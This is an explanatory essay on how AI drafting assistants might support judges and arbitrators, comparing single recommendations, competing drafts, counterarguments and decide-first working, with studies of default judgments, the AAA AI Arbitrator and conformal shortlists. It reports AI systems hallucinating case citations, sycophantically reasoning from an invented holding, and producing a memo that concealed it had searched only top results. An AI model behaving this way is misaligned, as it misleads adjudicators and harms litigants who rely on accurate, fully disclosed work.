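# How an AI drafting assistant should behave toward a human adjudicator

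## What a drafting assistant does for a judge, and four ways it could behave

An adjudicator is a person with authority to decide a dispute or a claim, such as a judge, an arbitrator, a tribunal member, or an official who rules on benefits or asylum. In busy systems, most adjudicators have law clerks or research attorneys who read the papers, look up the law and often write the first draft of the decision. An AI drafting assistant takes over some of this work by reading the case file and preparing text for the decision.

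*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares how courts in three countries have adopted such systems. Brazilian courts, facing what the article calls the world's highest rate of litigation, are building their own text-generating systems. Chinese courts use software that finds similar past cases and drafts judgments. American courts have moved more cautiously, through local pilots. Courts and vendors in the United States insist that a human makes the decision, but that leaves open what the assistant should give the judge beforehand. A neutral summary of the evidence is very different from a finished ruling for the landlord, even if the same judge signs the decision.

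### From the file to the signed decision

In an invented case, a tenant leaves a flat after two years and claims back her deposit of 1,500. The landlord has kept all of it, alleging that she stained the living-room carpet (900) and burned the kitchen worktop (600). He has photographs from the day she left and two invoices. She says both marks were there when she moved in. The check-in inventory, a signed list of the flat's condition at the start of the tenancy, would probably settle the matter, but it is missing. The file does contain a text message she sent in her first winter, apologising for "the mess in the living room". In this example, the law requires the landlord to prove the damage and allows him nothing for ordinary wear.

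The adjudicator starts by reading the file, which takes ten minutes here. Elsewhere it can take most of the working day. Ferrari and colleagues describe judges spending hours on pleadings that run to hundreds of pages and differ from one another in only a few features. An assistant can summarise all this, but the summary may leave out something important, as Ho and Martin (2026) show in *An AI Playground for the Courts*. They asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to analyse how a federal environmental council had answered public objections when it repealed its own regulations. In 18 minutes the model worked through more than 500,000 words of the docket's 88,800 comments and wrote a memorandum with precise citations. Ho and Martin had to inspect the log of its work to find that it had retrieved just the top ten results of each search, which a judge who saw only the memorandum could not have known.

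The judge must next decide the disputed facts, such as whether the tenant burned the worktop. An assistant can build a chronology, set each allegation beside the document that supports it, and flag that the inventory is missing. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) used a simulated court to test a tool that checks debt-collection files in roughly this way. An assistant can also suggest questions for the hearing. Ho and Martin showed a conference audience one real question from an appeals court and one written by a model, and the audience disagreed about which was which. But the model divided its questions among the issues according to how much space each took up in the parties' briefs, whereas judges often use a hearing to ask about what the parties avoided. In the deposit case, the most useful question may be one that neither side has raised, such as who last had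 the inventory.

An AI assistant's ability to read large amounts of text quickly is most clearly useful in legal research. Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court attached a 43-page survey of federal offices whose heads the president cannot remove without cause to a 2010 dissent. Ho and Martin report that a Stanford research system recovered 93% of his list in under an hour and found at least eight more offices that plausibly belonged on it. But they also cite an evaluation in which leading AI legal-research products hallucinated (produced false or unsupported material) between 17% and 33% of the time. In their own test, they found a subtler fault. When a question contained an invented holding (the rule a past case supposedly laid down), the model accepted it and reasoned from it. This is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view its user seems to hold, and it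 could mislead a judge who asks a leading question about the law.

Then the adjudicator chooses a result. This can be the shortest step to write down, such as "repay 1,500", "repay 600" or "repay nothing". It is also the step that the law most strictly reserves for the adjudicator, and an assistant can take part in it just by proposing an answer.

Last, the adjudicator writes reasons, so that the losing party learns why it lost and a higher court can check the work. Language models write reasons fluently, which makes it easy for a judge to sign a draft without noticing its mistakes. Ho and Martin recount that two federal judges acknowledged that people in their chambers had used AI to draft orders containing hallucinations. One judge had attributed invented quotations to the defendants and had described motions to dismiss as denied when they had succeeded. The Daily Journal's *Commissioner,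 now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026) reports that a California appeal court warned judges to verify authorities before signing orders, after a San Diego commissioner had approved one that cited fabricated cases.

Writing reasons also helps the adjudicator test her decision. To explain why the landlord may keep 900 for the carpet, she has to say what the text message proves, and she may find that it proves little. If the assistant writes that paragraph, she gets the explanation without doing the reasoning that might have changed her mind.

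In practice, judges do not take these steps in order, and help with one step affects the others. A summary of the deposit file that opens with the tenant's apology already favours the landlord, even if it does not say who should win. An assurance that the assistant only summarises is therefore weaker than it sounds.

### Ways of going wrong with advice

Four terms recur in the research on how people use advice from machines.

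- **Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's advice in place of one's own checking. Example: the adjudicator normally looks at every photograph, but signs a draft that calls the burn "recent" without opening the picture.
- **Anchoring** is the pull of a first figure or answer on a later judgment, even when that first figure is uninformative. Example: after seeing 900 in a draft she allows 800 for the carpet, though starting from a blank page she would have allowed 400.
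- **Over-reliance** is accepting wrong advice in a case one would have decided correctly alone. Example: she would rightly have ordered full repayment, but adopts a mistaken draft that lets the landlord keep everything.
- **Under-reliance** is rejecting correct advice in a case one would have decided wrongly alone. Example: she has forgotten that the landlord must prove the damage, the draft correctly applies that rule, and she waves it away because a machine wrote it.

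Automation bias and anchoring describe how the adjudicator thinks, while over-reliance and under-reliance describe how the case comes out. To count cases of over-reliance or under-reliance, one needs to know both the right answer and what the adjudicator would have done without help. Automation bias can occur without over-reliance. An adjudicator who signs a correct draft unread shows automation bias, but she has not over-relied in the sense above, because the advice was sound. A remedy for over-reliance, such as a stern warning on every draft, could also make under-reliance worse.

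### How much judges use these tools

The best figures on AI use in American federal courts come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they emailed a survey to 502 judges chosen at random from 1,738 active federal judges, and 112 answered. More than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% had never used any of the tools listed. With so few answers, the 22.4% could be off by seven or eight points in either direction by chance alone. Judges with strong feelings about AI may also have been more or less likely to reply than others, and only six appeals judges replied.

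Little of this use involves drafting decisions. Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Only 1.8%, or two of the 110 judges who answered the question, said they used AI to draft documents that go on file in a case, such as orders and opinions. Another 1.8% selected "make decisions" and 4.5% selected "inform decisions".

These numbers may be too low. On the same question, 51% of judges said they did not use AI in their work at all, including fifteen who had just reported using one of the named tools. Judges also reported more use by their staff than by themselves (39.8% for legal research), and some wrote that they did not know what their staff did with AI. A judge could therefore receive a memo containing AI-written analysis and truthfully answer that she uses no AI. It is also unclear what counts as using AI to "inform decisions", since legal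 research presumably does so. The answers are now a year old, and the field changes quickly.

By contrast, Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reported that every judge in a National Center for State Courts survey used generative AI, some of them to summarise long filings or draft written work. But those judges were early adopters, so the survey shows what keen users do without measuring how many there are.

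The clearest American example of a full drafting assistant is in Los Angeles, in the country's largest trial court, which receives about 1.2 million cases a year. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) reported that the court began a pilot in February 2026 with a tool from Learned Hand, a company that builds AI for judges. The tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to Learned Hand, a judge uploads the case materials and receives an organised record, research, analysis and a draft, all suited to the type of motion, with links back to the file. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* adds that the tool can use samples of a judge's own writing when it drafts tentative rulings. These are provisional decisions that California judges commonly release before a hearing so that the parties know what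 they have to argue against. A checking feature compares every sentence of a draft order with the sources it cites, which should catch an invented case but would not obviously catch a draft whose sentences are all true but which favours one side by what it omits.

When the pilot launched, KFI AM 640 reported that about six civil judges were already using the tool and had to review and edit any draft before it became a tentative ruling. In May 2026, however, a court spokesperson told CalMatters that the court was testing the tool on motions it had already decided, and was "several months, if not years" from putting such a tool into service. The contract, worth roughly $314,000, also allows tests on live cases, and the court would not say whether litigants knew about the testing. The pilot was due to run into early 2027.

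Neighbouring Riverside County has a smaller, $10,000 arrangement. Seven attorneys there were trying the tool, mainly for research memos, and the court's chief executive said they did not use it for tentative rulings. Learned Hand (2025) announced a contract with the Michigan Supreme Court in August 2025, and the company says trial courts in ten states use its technology.

Judges and lawyers in Los Angeles are already arguing about anchoring, though mostly without using the word. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, told reporters that a ruling proposed by a human clerk "greatly influences" a judge who has not yet taken a position. A judge outside the pilot made the same complaint about the AI, saying that even a draft a judge rejects becomes the reference point. The court's spokesman replied that judges have long had help from research attorneys and clerks, and that such help does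 not replace the judge's independent role. These are all opinions from people with a stake in the matter, and the pilot may not settle who is right. The court told CalMatters that it evaluates the tool by the standards it applies to law clerks: accurate research, sound analysis, neutral writing, and reliable work. A tool could meet all of these standards and still change which party wins if judges follow its drafts in close cases.

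### Four behaviours

A tentative ruling prepared before the judge has formed a view is one answer to the question of what an assistant should hand over. There are at least three others:

1. **One recommended outcome:** the assistant proposes a single result, with reasons.
2. **Competing drafts:** the assistant prepares separate drafts with equal care, each reaching a different result that the file could support.
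3. **Counterarguments:** the assistant sets out the best case against a stated view, whether that view is its own or the adjudicator's.
4. **Decide-first working:** the adjudicator records a result before the assistant says or drafts anything about the outcome.

Courts can mix these approaches. A counterargument needs something to argue against, so it has to follow either a recommendation or a view the adjudicator has stated. Decide-first working only determines when the assistant contributes, so once the adjudicator has written down "repay 600", the assistant can draft the reasons for that decision or argue against it.

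In all four, the assistant can organise the file and find the law beforehand. In the deposit case, all four would start from the same photographs, invoices and text message, with no inventory. They differ in whether the adjudicator sees a proposed figure before she has settled on her own, and in how many figures she sees.

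## The case for recommending one outcome

An assistant that recommends one outcome in the deposit case might give the adjudicator a two-page draft ordering the landlord to repay 1,500 because he has not shown who made either mark. She reads the draft, checks the file where she has doubts, changes what she disagrees with and signs.

People who favour recommending one outcome usually start by noting that court staff with too little time already get a fair number of cases wrong. They argue that the assistant should be compared with that record rather than with a careful judge who has enough time. They add that a definite answer is quick to check because the reader knows what to look for. They also expect one tool applying one standard to treat like cases alike, which clerks working separately may not do.

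### What a court missed in four minutes

The best evidence that overloaded courts err comes from default judgments, which a court grants when the defendant never answers the claim. With no defendant to point out flaws in the claimant's papers, the court has to find them itself. In Los Angeles, defendants answer only 6% of debt-collection cases, and court staff review up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in such cases each year. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, research attorneys there have about four minutes for each file, which averages 55 pages.

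The researchers, most of them at Stanford, audited 188 cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the court had granted judgment to a debt buyer, a company that buys unpaid debts and sues to collect them. Three law students separately marked each case against a guide that the team had written with the court's own judges and attorneys, and the majority answer counted as correct. By that measure:

- 4% of the judgments should never have been granted, for instance because the claim was too old to bring;
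- 10% should have been for less money, because the amounts in the request and the original complaint did not match;
- 32% should have waited until the debt buyer amended its papers.

At this court's volume, four percent could mean more than a thousand wrongful judgments a year, and a judgment can lead to deductions from someone's wages. About half the sample was a random draw of requests for judgment. The court had granted all of them, including six that the auditors would have refused.

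The auditors' answers are a little uncertain. Before the majority vote, the auditors agreed with one another on 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the requirement. But most cases are in order, so auditors who mostly ticked "satisfied" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 on the requirements where the auditors found any defects.

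### Quotes first, recommendation second

The team then built the Default Assistant, a tool that gives court staff a recommendation on each of seven requirements. The debt buyer must show that the defendant agreed to the debt, and someone with personal knowledge of the records must have sworn to them. Sworn evidence must support the balance, the debtor's last known address, and each sale of the debt. The last payment must fall within a four-year time limit. The debt buyer must not request more than it claimed in its complaint.

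The tool works through each requirement in this order:

1. Software converts the scanned file into text and keeps it divided by page, so that tables stay whole.
2. A search picks out the four or ten pages closest in meaning to the legal question.
3. A language model (OpenAI's GPT-4.1, now several generations old) copies out the quotes and tables needed to answer it.
4. Conventional matching software looks for each extract in the original file. It replaces the model's copy with the exact text and discards any extract it cannot find.
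5. Only then does the model write "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation citing the extracts that survived. The reviewer can open the cited page with the passage highlighted.

Many systems write an answer and its citations together, or write the answer and then look for sources. The researchers cite earlier experiments that found fewer unsupported claims when the evidence came before the answer. The fourth step also rules out invented quotations, which embarrassed the federal judges whose chambers had used AI to draft orders.

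A citation cannot rule out that the model misread the quote or that the search missed a relevant page. Suppose the complaint gives the last payment as December 2022, but a bank statement forty pages later shows 2018. A reviewer who opens the citation will find the 2022 date but not the bank statement. The researchers report that the search rarely missed relevant pages in the cases they used to develop the tool.

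### Sixty-six students and a checklist

To test whether the tool helps people, the team recruited 66 law students and trained them for 80 minutes with material designed with one of the court's research attorneys. Each student then reviewed 12 real cases, with at most ten minutes per case. All the students saw the same files and checklist of requirements, but only half, chosen at random, also saw the tool's recommendations and citations. Each group completed 204 case reviews.

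Students working alone judged about 88% of requirements correctly, and students using the tool about 94%, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. (The 6.0% in the study's abstract is the same gain as a share of the starting accuracy.) The average time per requirement fell by 25.9%, from about 49 seconds to 37. The tool helped most where a reviewer has to search many pages for one fact. Errors fell by 62% on the balance, 48% on the debtor's address and 47% on the date of last payment.

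It matters which errors went away. The table sorts the results by what the court ought to have done about a defect.

| Defect that should lead the court to | Reviews of cases with the defect | Defects caught: alone / with tool | Cases without the defect passed: alone / with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse judgment | 11 | 73% / 82% | 82% / 91% |
| reduce the amount | 18 | 61% / 94% | 93% / 91% |
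| require amendment | 44 | 86% / 89% | 69% / 82% |

For the defects in the first row, students caught nine out of 11 instead of eight, an improvement of one review. The improvement in the second row is more impressive. In the third, most of the gain came from students no longer objecting to papers that were in order. That makes reviews more accurate, but it helps debt buyers, and the audit had found that the court already let too much through. The unaided students were much stricter than the court, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a court that refuses almost nothing would start refusing more. The researchers think the benefit could be larger in such a court.

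The students caught most of the tool's mistakes rather than simply copying it. The tool alone was right on about 93% of requirements, and students using it scored slightly higher than that on six of the seven, though chance could explain the difference. Some over-reliance remained across requirements, but it affected only a few cases on any one of them, and the benefit of accepting correct advice outweighed it. The researchers could only estimate over-reliance by comparing different students on the same file, because they could not know what any one student would have decided without the tool.

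It is unclear how far this finding carries over to a court. Court staff often have months of experience and hundreds of cases behind them, which might make them better at spotting the tool's errors or just quicker to accept its advice without checking. They also have four minutes, while the students had ten. With less time, reviewers without the tool would probably miss more, which favours the tool, but reviewers using it might also open fewer citations. The checklist could have raised accuracy in both groups, and the court's standard procedure doesn't include one. A four-hour session also cannot show how people treat a tool after months in which it has nearly always been right. The team plans a year-long study with the court, which should help answer that question.

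The experiment also compared the tool only with no AI help, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the recommendation and how much from the quotations beside it. A study of a different task gives some reason to credit the quotations. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. AI highlighting of the text cut their time by about 30% with no measured loss of quality, while a one-sentence AI summary made no difference.

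### Treating like cases alike

The Los Angeles team also tested whether the tool treated defendants differently based on their names. They ran each of 155 cases eight times, replacing the defendant's name throughout the file with names that Americans tend to associate with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white men and women. Average accuracy differed by less than 0.8 percentage points between any two groups compared, and statistical analysis ruled out differences of more than two points.

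This is good evidence about names, but it does not cover addresses or spending patterns, which can also reveal who someone is. It also tests the tool without its human user. The researchers suggest that factual questions tied to quoted text leave less room for bias than open-ended opinions. If so, the result may not apply to a draft that assesses whether the tenant is telling the truth.

In an older experiment, reported in *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier put to 31 US federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried to prompt the model to behave more like the judges, but failed. People who want like cases treated alike will think the model did better, but those who think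 sympathy sometimes helps judges notice something the rules have missed will not want it removed from every case at once.

Consistency also applies to mistakes. If a shared tool misapplies the four-year limit, it gets everyone's cases wrong in the same direction, whereas a clerk who misunderstands the limit affects only her own cases. A shared mistake is at least easier to correct once someone notices it. Several Los Angeles judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, and if they adopt it, a court that relies on software must get the software changed as well. The researchers built the tool so that staff can edit each requirement separately, but they regard this kind of lock-in as unsolved.

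### An award drafted for approval

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, has taken the single recommendation further. Its "AI Arbitrator" counts as a drafting assistant here because it prepares a complete award for a human arbitrator to sign. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that the association trained it on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 construction cases.

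In the process described on the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties upload their arguments and evidence, and the system summarises them. The parties correct the summaries, then comment on a broader summary of the case with a timeline. Mayer Brown (2025) sees value in this stage because parties often feel that an arbitrator has not understood their evidence or arguments. The system then lists the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, analyses each one, and takes the arbitrator's feedback on the analyses before drafting the award. The parties never see the issue analyses or the draft award, so only the arbitrator can notice if the draft favours the wrong party.

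The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) do not quite match its insistence that only the human decides. Under the rules, the parties consent to the AI making "a preliminary decision", which the arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite. The AI also selects that arbitrator from the association's roster. The award is normally due within five business days after the parties' feedback ends. After issuing it, the arbitrator can correct clerical and calculation errors but cannot revisit the decision on the claims.

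The system has been used very little in real disputes. It opened in November 2025, and Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026, the system takes only claims for money and offers no binding arbitration in California.

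The American Arbitration Association advertises decisions 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing, so they are best treated as a forecast. The forecast is not very settled, since Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) quotes the association's estimate that cases will take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40% or more.

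California has since passed SB 574, which became law on September 30, 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 574*, 2026). A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version described a general ban on arbitrators delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, and listed the association as an opponent. The bill still included the rule against delegation when the law firm Farella Braun + Martel reviewed it in *SB 574 Advances*, shortly before enactment.

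### When approval is more than a formality

The obvious worry is that the adjudicator's approval becomes a formality. A sensible-looking draft gives its reader little reason to work through the case from the beginning, and every approval that causes no trouble makes the next one easier. Judges do follow advice to some extent, as later evidence will show. Financial pressure adds to the risk. McKinsey, which helped build the AI Arbitrator, mentions a goal of ten times the present caseload capacity in *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI*. Unless the number of arbitrators grows almost as fast, each award will get much less of an arbitrator's time.

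The association's July release notes show how an arbitrator's review can fall short in practice. Until that release, arbitrators could move on to setting the amount of an award before giving the required feedback on the key issues. The notes also list four faults that had not yet been fixed, including a summary page that could wrongly indicate that the claimant had submitted no position statement. An arbitrator who reads only the summary, and not the file, may miss that error.

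It is also hard to tell from outside when an adjudicator's review is a formality. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports a Canadian decision that set aside an award because of excessive reliance on AI, and raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance without glaring signs such as hallucinations.

Defenders of the AI Arbitrator point to the human who signs the award. The American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* argues that an arbitrator brings legal judgment and professional responsibility that the system lacks, and remains responsible for the award. In *From Skeptic to Steward*, Pipkin, a construction arbitrator, describes helping to test the system in 2025. He began as a sceptic and came to trust it partly because an arbitrator would review, revise and sign each award. He sits on the association's panel, and his article appeared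 on its website. Restating the duty to review a draft does not answer the objection that people will neglect that duty.

The better reply is that citations make an answer quick to check. A reviewer who can open the highlighted passage in a few seconds has less reason to skip the check, and she can confirm the answer without repeating the search. The AI Arbitrator's draft awards also cite the record. The Los Angeles researchers recommend looking for tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they can produce one, and their results mostly fit that advice. Reviewers saved around 30% of their time on the four requirements that involve searching many pages for specific facts. They saved 18% on tracing a debt through its successive owners, which takes more reasoning, and that smaller saving could be due to chance.

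So the reply holds when a passage in the file settles the question and a reader can see that it does. In the deposit case, it holds for whether the two invoices add up to 1,500, but not for whether the tenant was apologising for the carpet stain. A citation could accurately quote the words "the mess in the living room", and the adjudicator would still have to decide what they meant. For the share of the 900 that reflects ordinary wear, there may be no passage to cite. In both cases, she can check the draft's answer only by working out her own.

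Missing evidence is also hard to verify, since no quotation can prove that the inventory is nowhere in the file. An adjudicator may skip even a check that takes little effort. The websites in the Los Angeles experiment recorded decisions, time and confidence, so the data don't show how often students opened a cited page.

The association partly accepts this boundary. In October 2025 it answered "Not yet" when asked whether its system suits complex or subjective cases, and it excludes disputes with live witnesses. But a dispute without witnesses can still require judgment. Two builders' reports may disagree about whether a wall was badly built, and choosing between them on paper is no more mechanical than choosing between the builders in person. A draft award states that choice as confidently as it states the invoice total. The Los Angeles tool avoids some of this trouble by making a separate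 recommendation on each requirement, with the evidence beside it, so the reviewer can reject one answer without reworking a finished decision.

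## The case for drafting each possible outcome

The adjudicator could defensibly decide the deposit case in more than one way. She could find that the landlord has proved neither mark and order him to repay 1,500. She could also read the tenant's apology as an admission about the carpet and let the landlord keep some or all of the 900. Supporters of competing drafts think the assistant should write up each of these results as well as it can and leave the choice to her. If she sees only a draft for full repayment, she could check every citation in it without seeing the landlord's best reading of the text message.

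### Evidence for every option

This position draws largely on research on decision aids in general. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, asks readers to imagine two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always names an answer and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against as many options as you like, but never names an answer. When Miller put the choice to an audience, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, though the names may have swayed them.

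Miller calls Prudence's approach evaluative AI. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions starts with seven possible conditions and sets aside the four unlikely ones. The doctor can then open each of the other three and see which features of the lesion count for and against it. Miller expects less over-reliance and under-reliance because there is no recommendation to follow or reject. But he limits the proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions that an accountable person makes fairly rarely and has time to explore. A contested hearing fits that description much better than a default judgment that gets four minutes.

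The evidence can even have a number attached. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a measure called weight of evidence, which compares how probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true and if it is false:

weight of evidence = log [ P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false) ]

Suppose 30% of tenants who had stained a carpet would send an apology like the one in the file, and 10% of tenants who had not. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. A positive logarithm supports the hypothesis that the tenant stained the carpet, so the apology helps the landlord. Nobody knows the two percentages, so a drafting assistant would probably have to describe the evidence in words.

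Le and colleagues tried the approach on 302 members of the public, who judged whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. One group saw a model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the evidence for and against each price, but no prediction. When the model was wrong, the first group's answers matched its prediction 74% of the time and the second group's 53%. When it was right, the first group's answers differed from its prediction 18% of the time and the second group's 24%. The researchers had chosen the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them, which rewards people for ignoring it.

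A later experiment is closer to legal work. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal social-media posts and pick the legal provision that each post broke. A third worked alone, a third saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. When the AI favoured the wrong provision, 46% of people shown a single suggestion chose correctly, compared with 74% of those shown arguments. When it favoured the right provision, the figures were 87% and 82%, a difference that could be due to chance.

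Taken at face value, these figures imply that the arguments lead to more correct choices overall than the single suggestion only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in seven. The Los Angeles default-judgment tool was wrong on about 7% of requirements, so by this rough measure its designers were right to have it make recommendations. There is no comparable error rate for questions like what the tenant's apology meant, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure one.

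### From the clinic to formal argument

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) uses Miller's framework to interpret what happened in a Norwegian children's clinic. For 18 months, the researchers followed a team that was building a system to estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. The developers expected the clinicians to ask how the model worked, but a specialist asked to see what it had detected in the video. The team responded with a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could rewatch the stretches that had raised the score.

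For the eighth of nine infants, the system put the risk at 76%, while the clinicians thought it was low. The specialist's first thought was "what did I miss?" She rewatched the video and did another assessment. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of the condition, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

The clinicians took the evidence seriously without deferring to it, which is what a court would want. But the study is weaker support for competing drafts, because the system still gave a single score and the clinicians saw it only after they had decided on treatment. The study also did not measure whether their decisions improved. Sporsem and colleagues warn that the graph created extra work, and that clinicians who recognise their own reasoning in the highlighted clips may wrongly believe they understand the model.

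*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal basis for the approach. It represents the evidence and the hypotheses as a network of arguments. Each argument starts with a weight between 0 and 1, and weighted links show which arguments support or attack others. A formula then uses the network to calculate each argument's final strength. In the deposit case, the apology would support "the tenant stained the carpet", and an argument that "the mess" meant something else would attack the apology. An adjudicator who thinks the apology proves little could lower its weight and see what changes.

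The proposal includes some principles a court would recognise. For example, two hypotheses with the same evidence must rank equally, and new evidence for a hypothesis must never lower its rank.

But the output is a ranking. In the paper's medical example, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40 and a bronchodilator gets 0.31. Yin and colleagues regard the ranking as the system's preferences rather than a decision, but unless there is a tie for first place, a reader will reasonably take the top entry as a recommendation. They report no experiment, and they assume that someone has already extracted the arguments correctly, a step they call the main bottleneck. They also note that users could feed the system misleading evidence. In court, both parties would have a motive to do so.

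### Two drafts, one memo or a shortlist

Two complete draft decisions help the adjudicator most, because the reasoning in each must lead to an order, which makes gaps easier to spot than in a list of points. But the number of possible results grows quickly. The deposit case, with two disputed marks, has four results even without considering wear and tear, and a building dispute with ten separate defects has 1,024. Competing drafts therefore work best for one disputed issue at a time, with shared text for the rest of the decision.

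A neutral memo is more modest. It sets out the facts and the law once, proposes no result, and lists the points on each side:

| Question | For the landlord | For the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Did she stain the carpet? | She apologised for "the mess in the living room", and he photographed the stain on the day she left. | The apology does not mention the carpet, and no inventory shows that the carpet was clean when she moved in. |
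| Did she burn the worktop? | He photographed the burn on the day she left. | No message or other document links her to the burn, and there is no inventory. |

The memo is quick to read, but the adjudicator must then write the reasons herself or ask for a draft once she has decided. The memo may not make writing them easier. In the experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues, people who had seen arguments on several options wrote no better reasons than the others. A table also gives strong and weak points the same amount of space.

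A shortlist leaves out the untenable results and presents the others, either as bare figures or with a draft for each. Someone has to choose the cut-off. Miller suggests keeping every option whose probability is close enough to the highest, which leaves open how close is enough. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) traces to Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators in the 1990s, uses past cases to set the cut-off.

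### How a conformal shortlist works

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a simple version that starts with a model that gives each possible result a probability:

1. Collect past cases that the model did not see in training and whose results the court has recorded.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the actual result. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
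3. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. With n past cases, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the cut-off.
4. In a new case, score every possible result in the same way, and list each one whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose a court has nine past deposit cases and accepts an error rate of 20%. The sorted scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85. The cut-off is the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.70, so the shortlist includes any result with a probability of at least 0.30. In the tenant's case, the model gives 0.45 to "repay 1,500", 0.35 to "repay 600", 0.12 to "repay 900" and 0.08 to "repay nothing". The adjudicator gets a shortlist of the first two.

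The method guarantees that the list will contain the actual result with a probability of at least 1 − α, here 80%. If the new case is the same kind of case as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are put in order, and in eight of those places it is no higher than the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the model is terrible, but the lists will then be long and useless. A small sample can also make the lists too long. With nine cases and an error rate of 5%, the cut-off would be the tenth score, which does not exist, so the method has to list every possible result.

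The 80% is an average over many cases, so performance on unusual ones can still be poor. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) applied the method to cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The system could proceed alone when the list contained one result, but sent the case to a human when it contained two. A drafting assistant could use the same signal to choose between writing one draft and two. When Claude Opus 4.8 assessed the facts, the lists contained the court's actual result 91.3% of the time, against a target of 90%.

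However, the court had found a violation in about 90% of the full set of 1,000 cases. Saka, who works for a legal-AI company, also tuned a system to keep its error rate below 5% for each result separately. The error rate for "no violation" exceeded that limit in 46% of trial runs, because there were too few such cases to set a reliable threshold. A court's shortlists could likewise meet their overall target while often omitting the result the court rarely reaches.

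The simple version can also leave the list empty when the adjudicator most needs to see the options. If the model gave all four deposit results a probability of 0.25, none would reach 0.30. Saka fills an empty list with the single most likely result, but in a court this could make a very uncertain case look clear, so listing every result would be safer.

### When the past is a poor guide

The guarantee covers the result that the court recorded, which may be wrong. In the random sample of Los Angeles default judgments, all were granted, some of them wrongly. A shortlist calibrated on that sample would contain only "grant", and it would match the recorded result in every case in the sample.

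Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, found a related problem in dermatology, where specialists often disagree and a dataset may keep only the majority's answer. They calibrated lists of possible skin conditions to include the majority's answer 72% of the time, a rate called coverage. When they measured coverage against the specialists' full range of opinions, it fell short of that target by 10% on average. They propose calibrating on the spread of opinions instead. A court could do the same by having several adjudicators decide the same old files, but this would be expensive, and the adjudicators could still be wrong.

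New cases may also differ from old ones. If a new statute required tenants to disprove damage, the nine old deposit cases would be a poor guide to the tenth, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Even without a change in the law, an argument that no court has accepted will get a low probability however good it is. A conformal list removes results because they are unlikely, but a judge should rule out a result only if it is untenable. The assistant could therefore reasonably use the method to add a result it had overlooked, but not as the only ground for leaving one out.

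### Objections to competing drafts

False balance makes a question with only one good answer look open. Language models can write a fluent draft for almost any side. If the tenant had admitted in writing that she burned the worktop, a polished draft in her favour on that point would suggest a doubt that the file does not support. In the audited Los Angeles default judgments, a drafted refusal in every file would have been a distraction 24 times out of 25.

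Supporters reply that they want competing drafts only where the file supports more than one result, and that the assistant should say so when one side is weak. This is sensible, but it requires the assistant to judge which cases are open. An adjudicator who receives a single draft will know that the assistant considers the matter settled, so the assistant still makes recommendations, but only where it sees one tenable answer.

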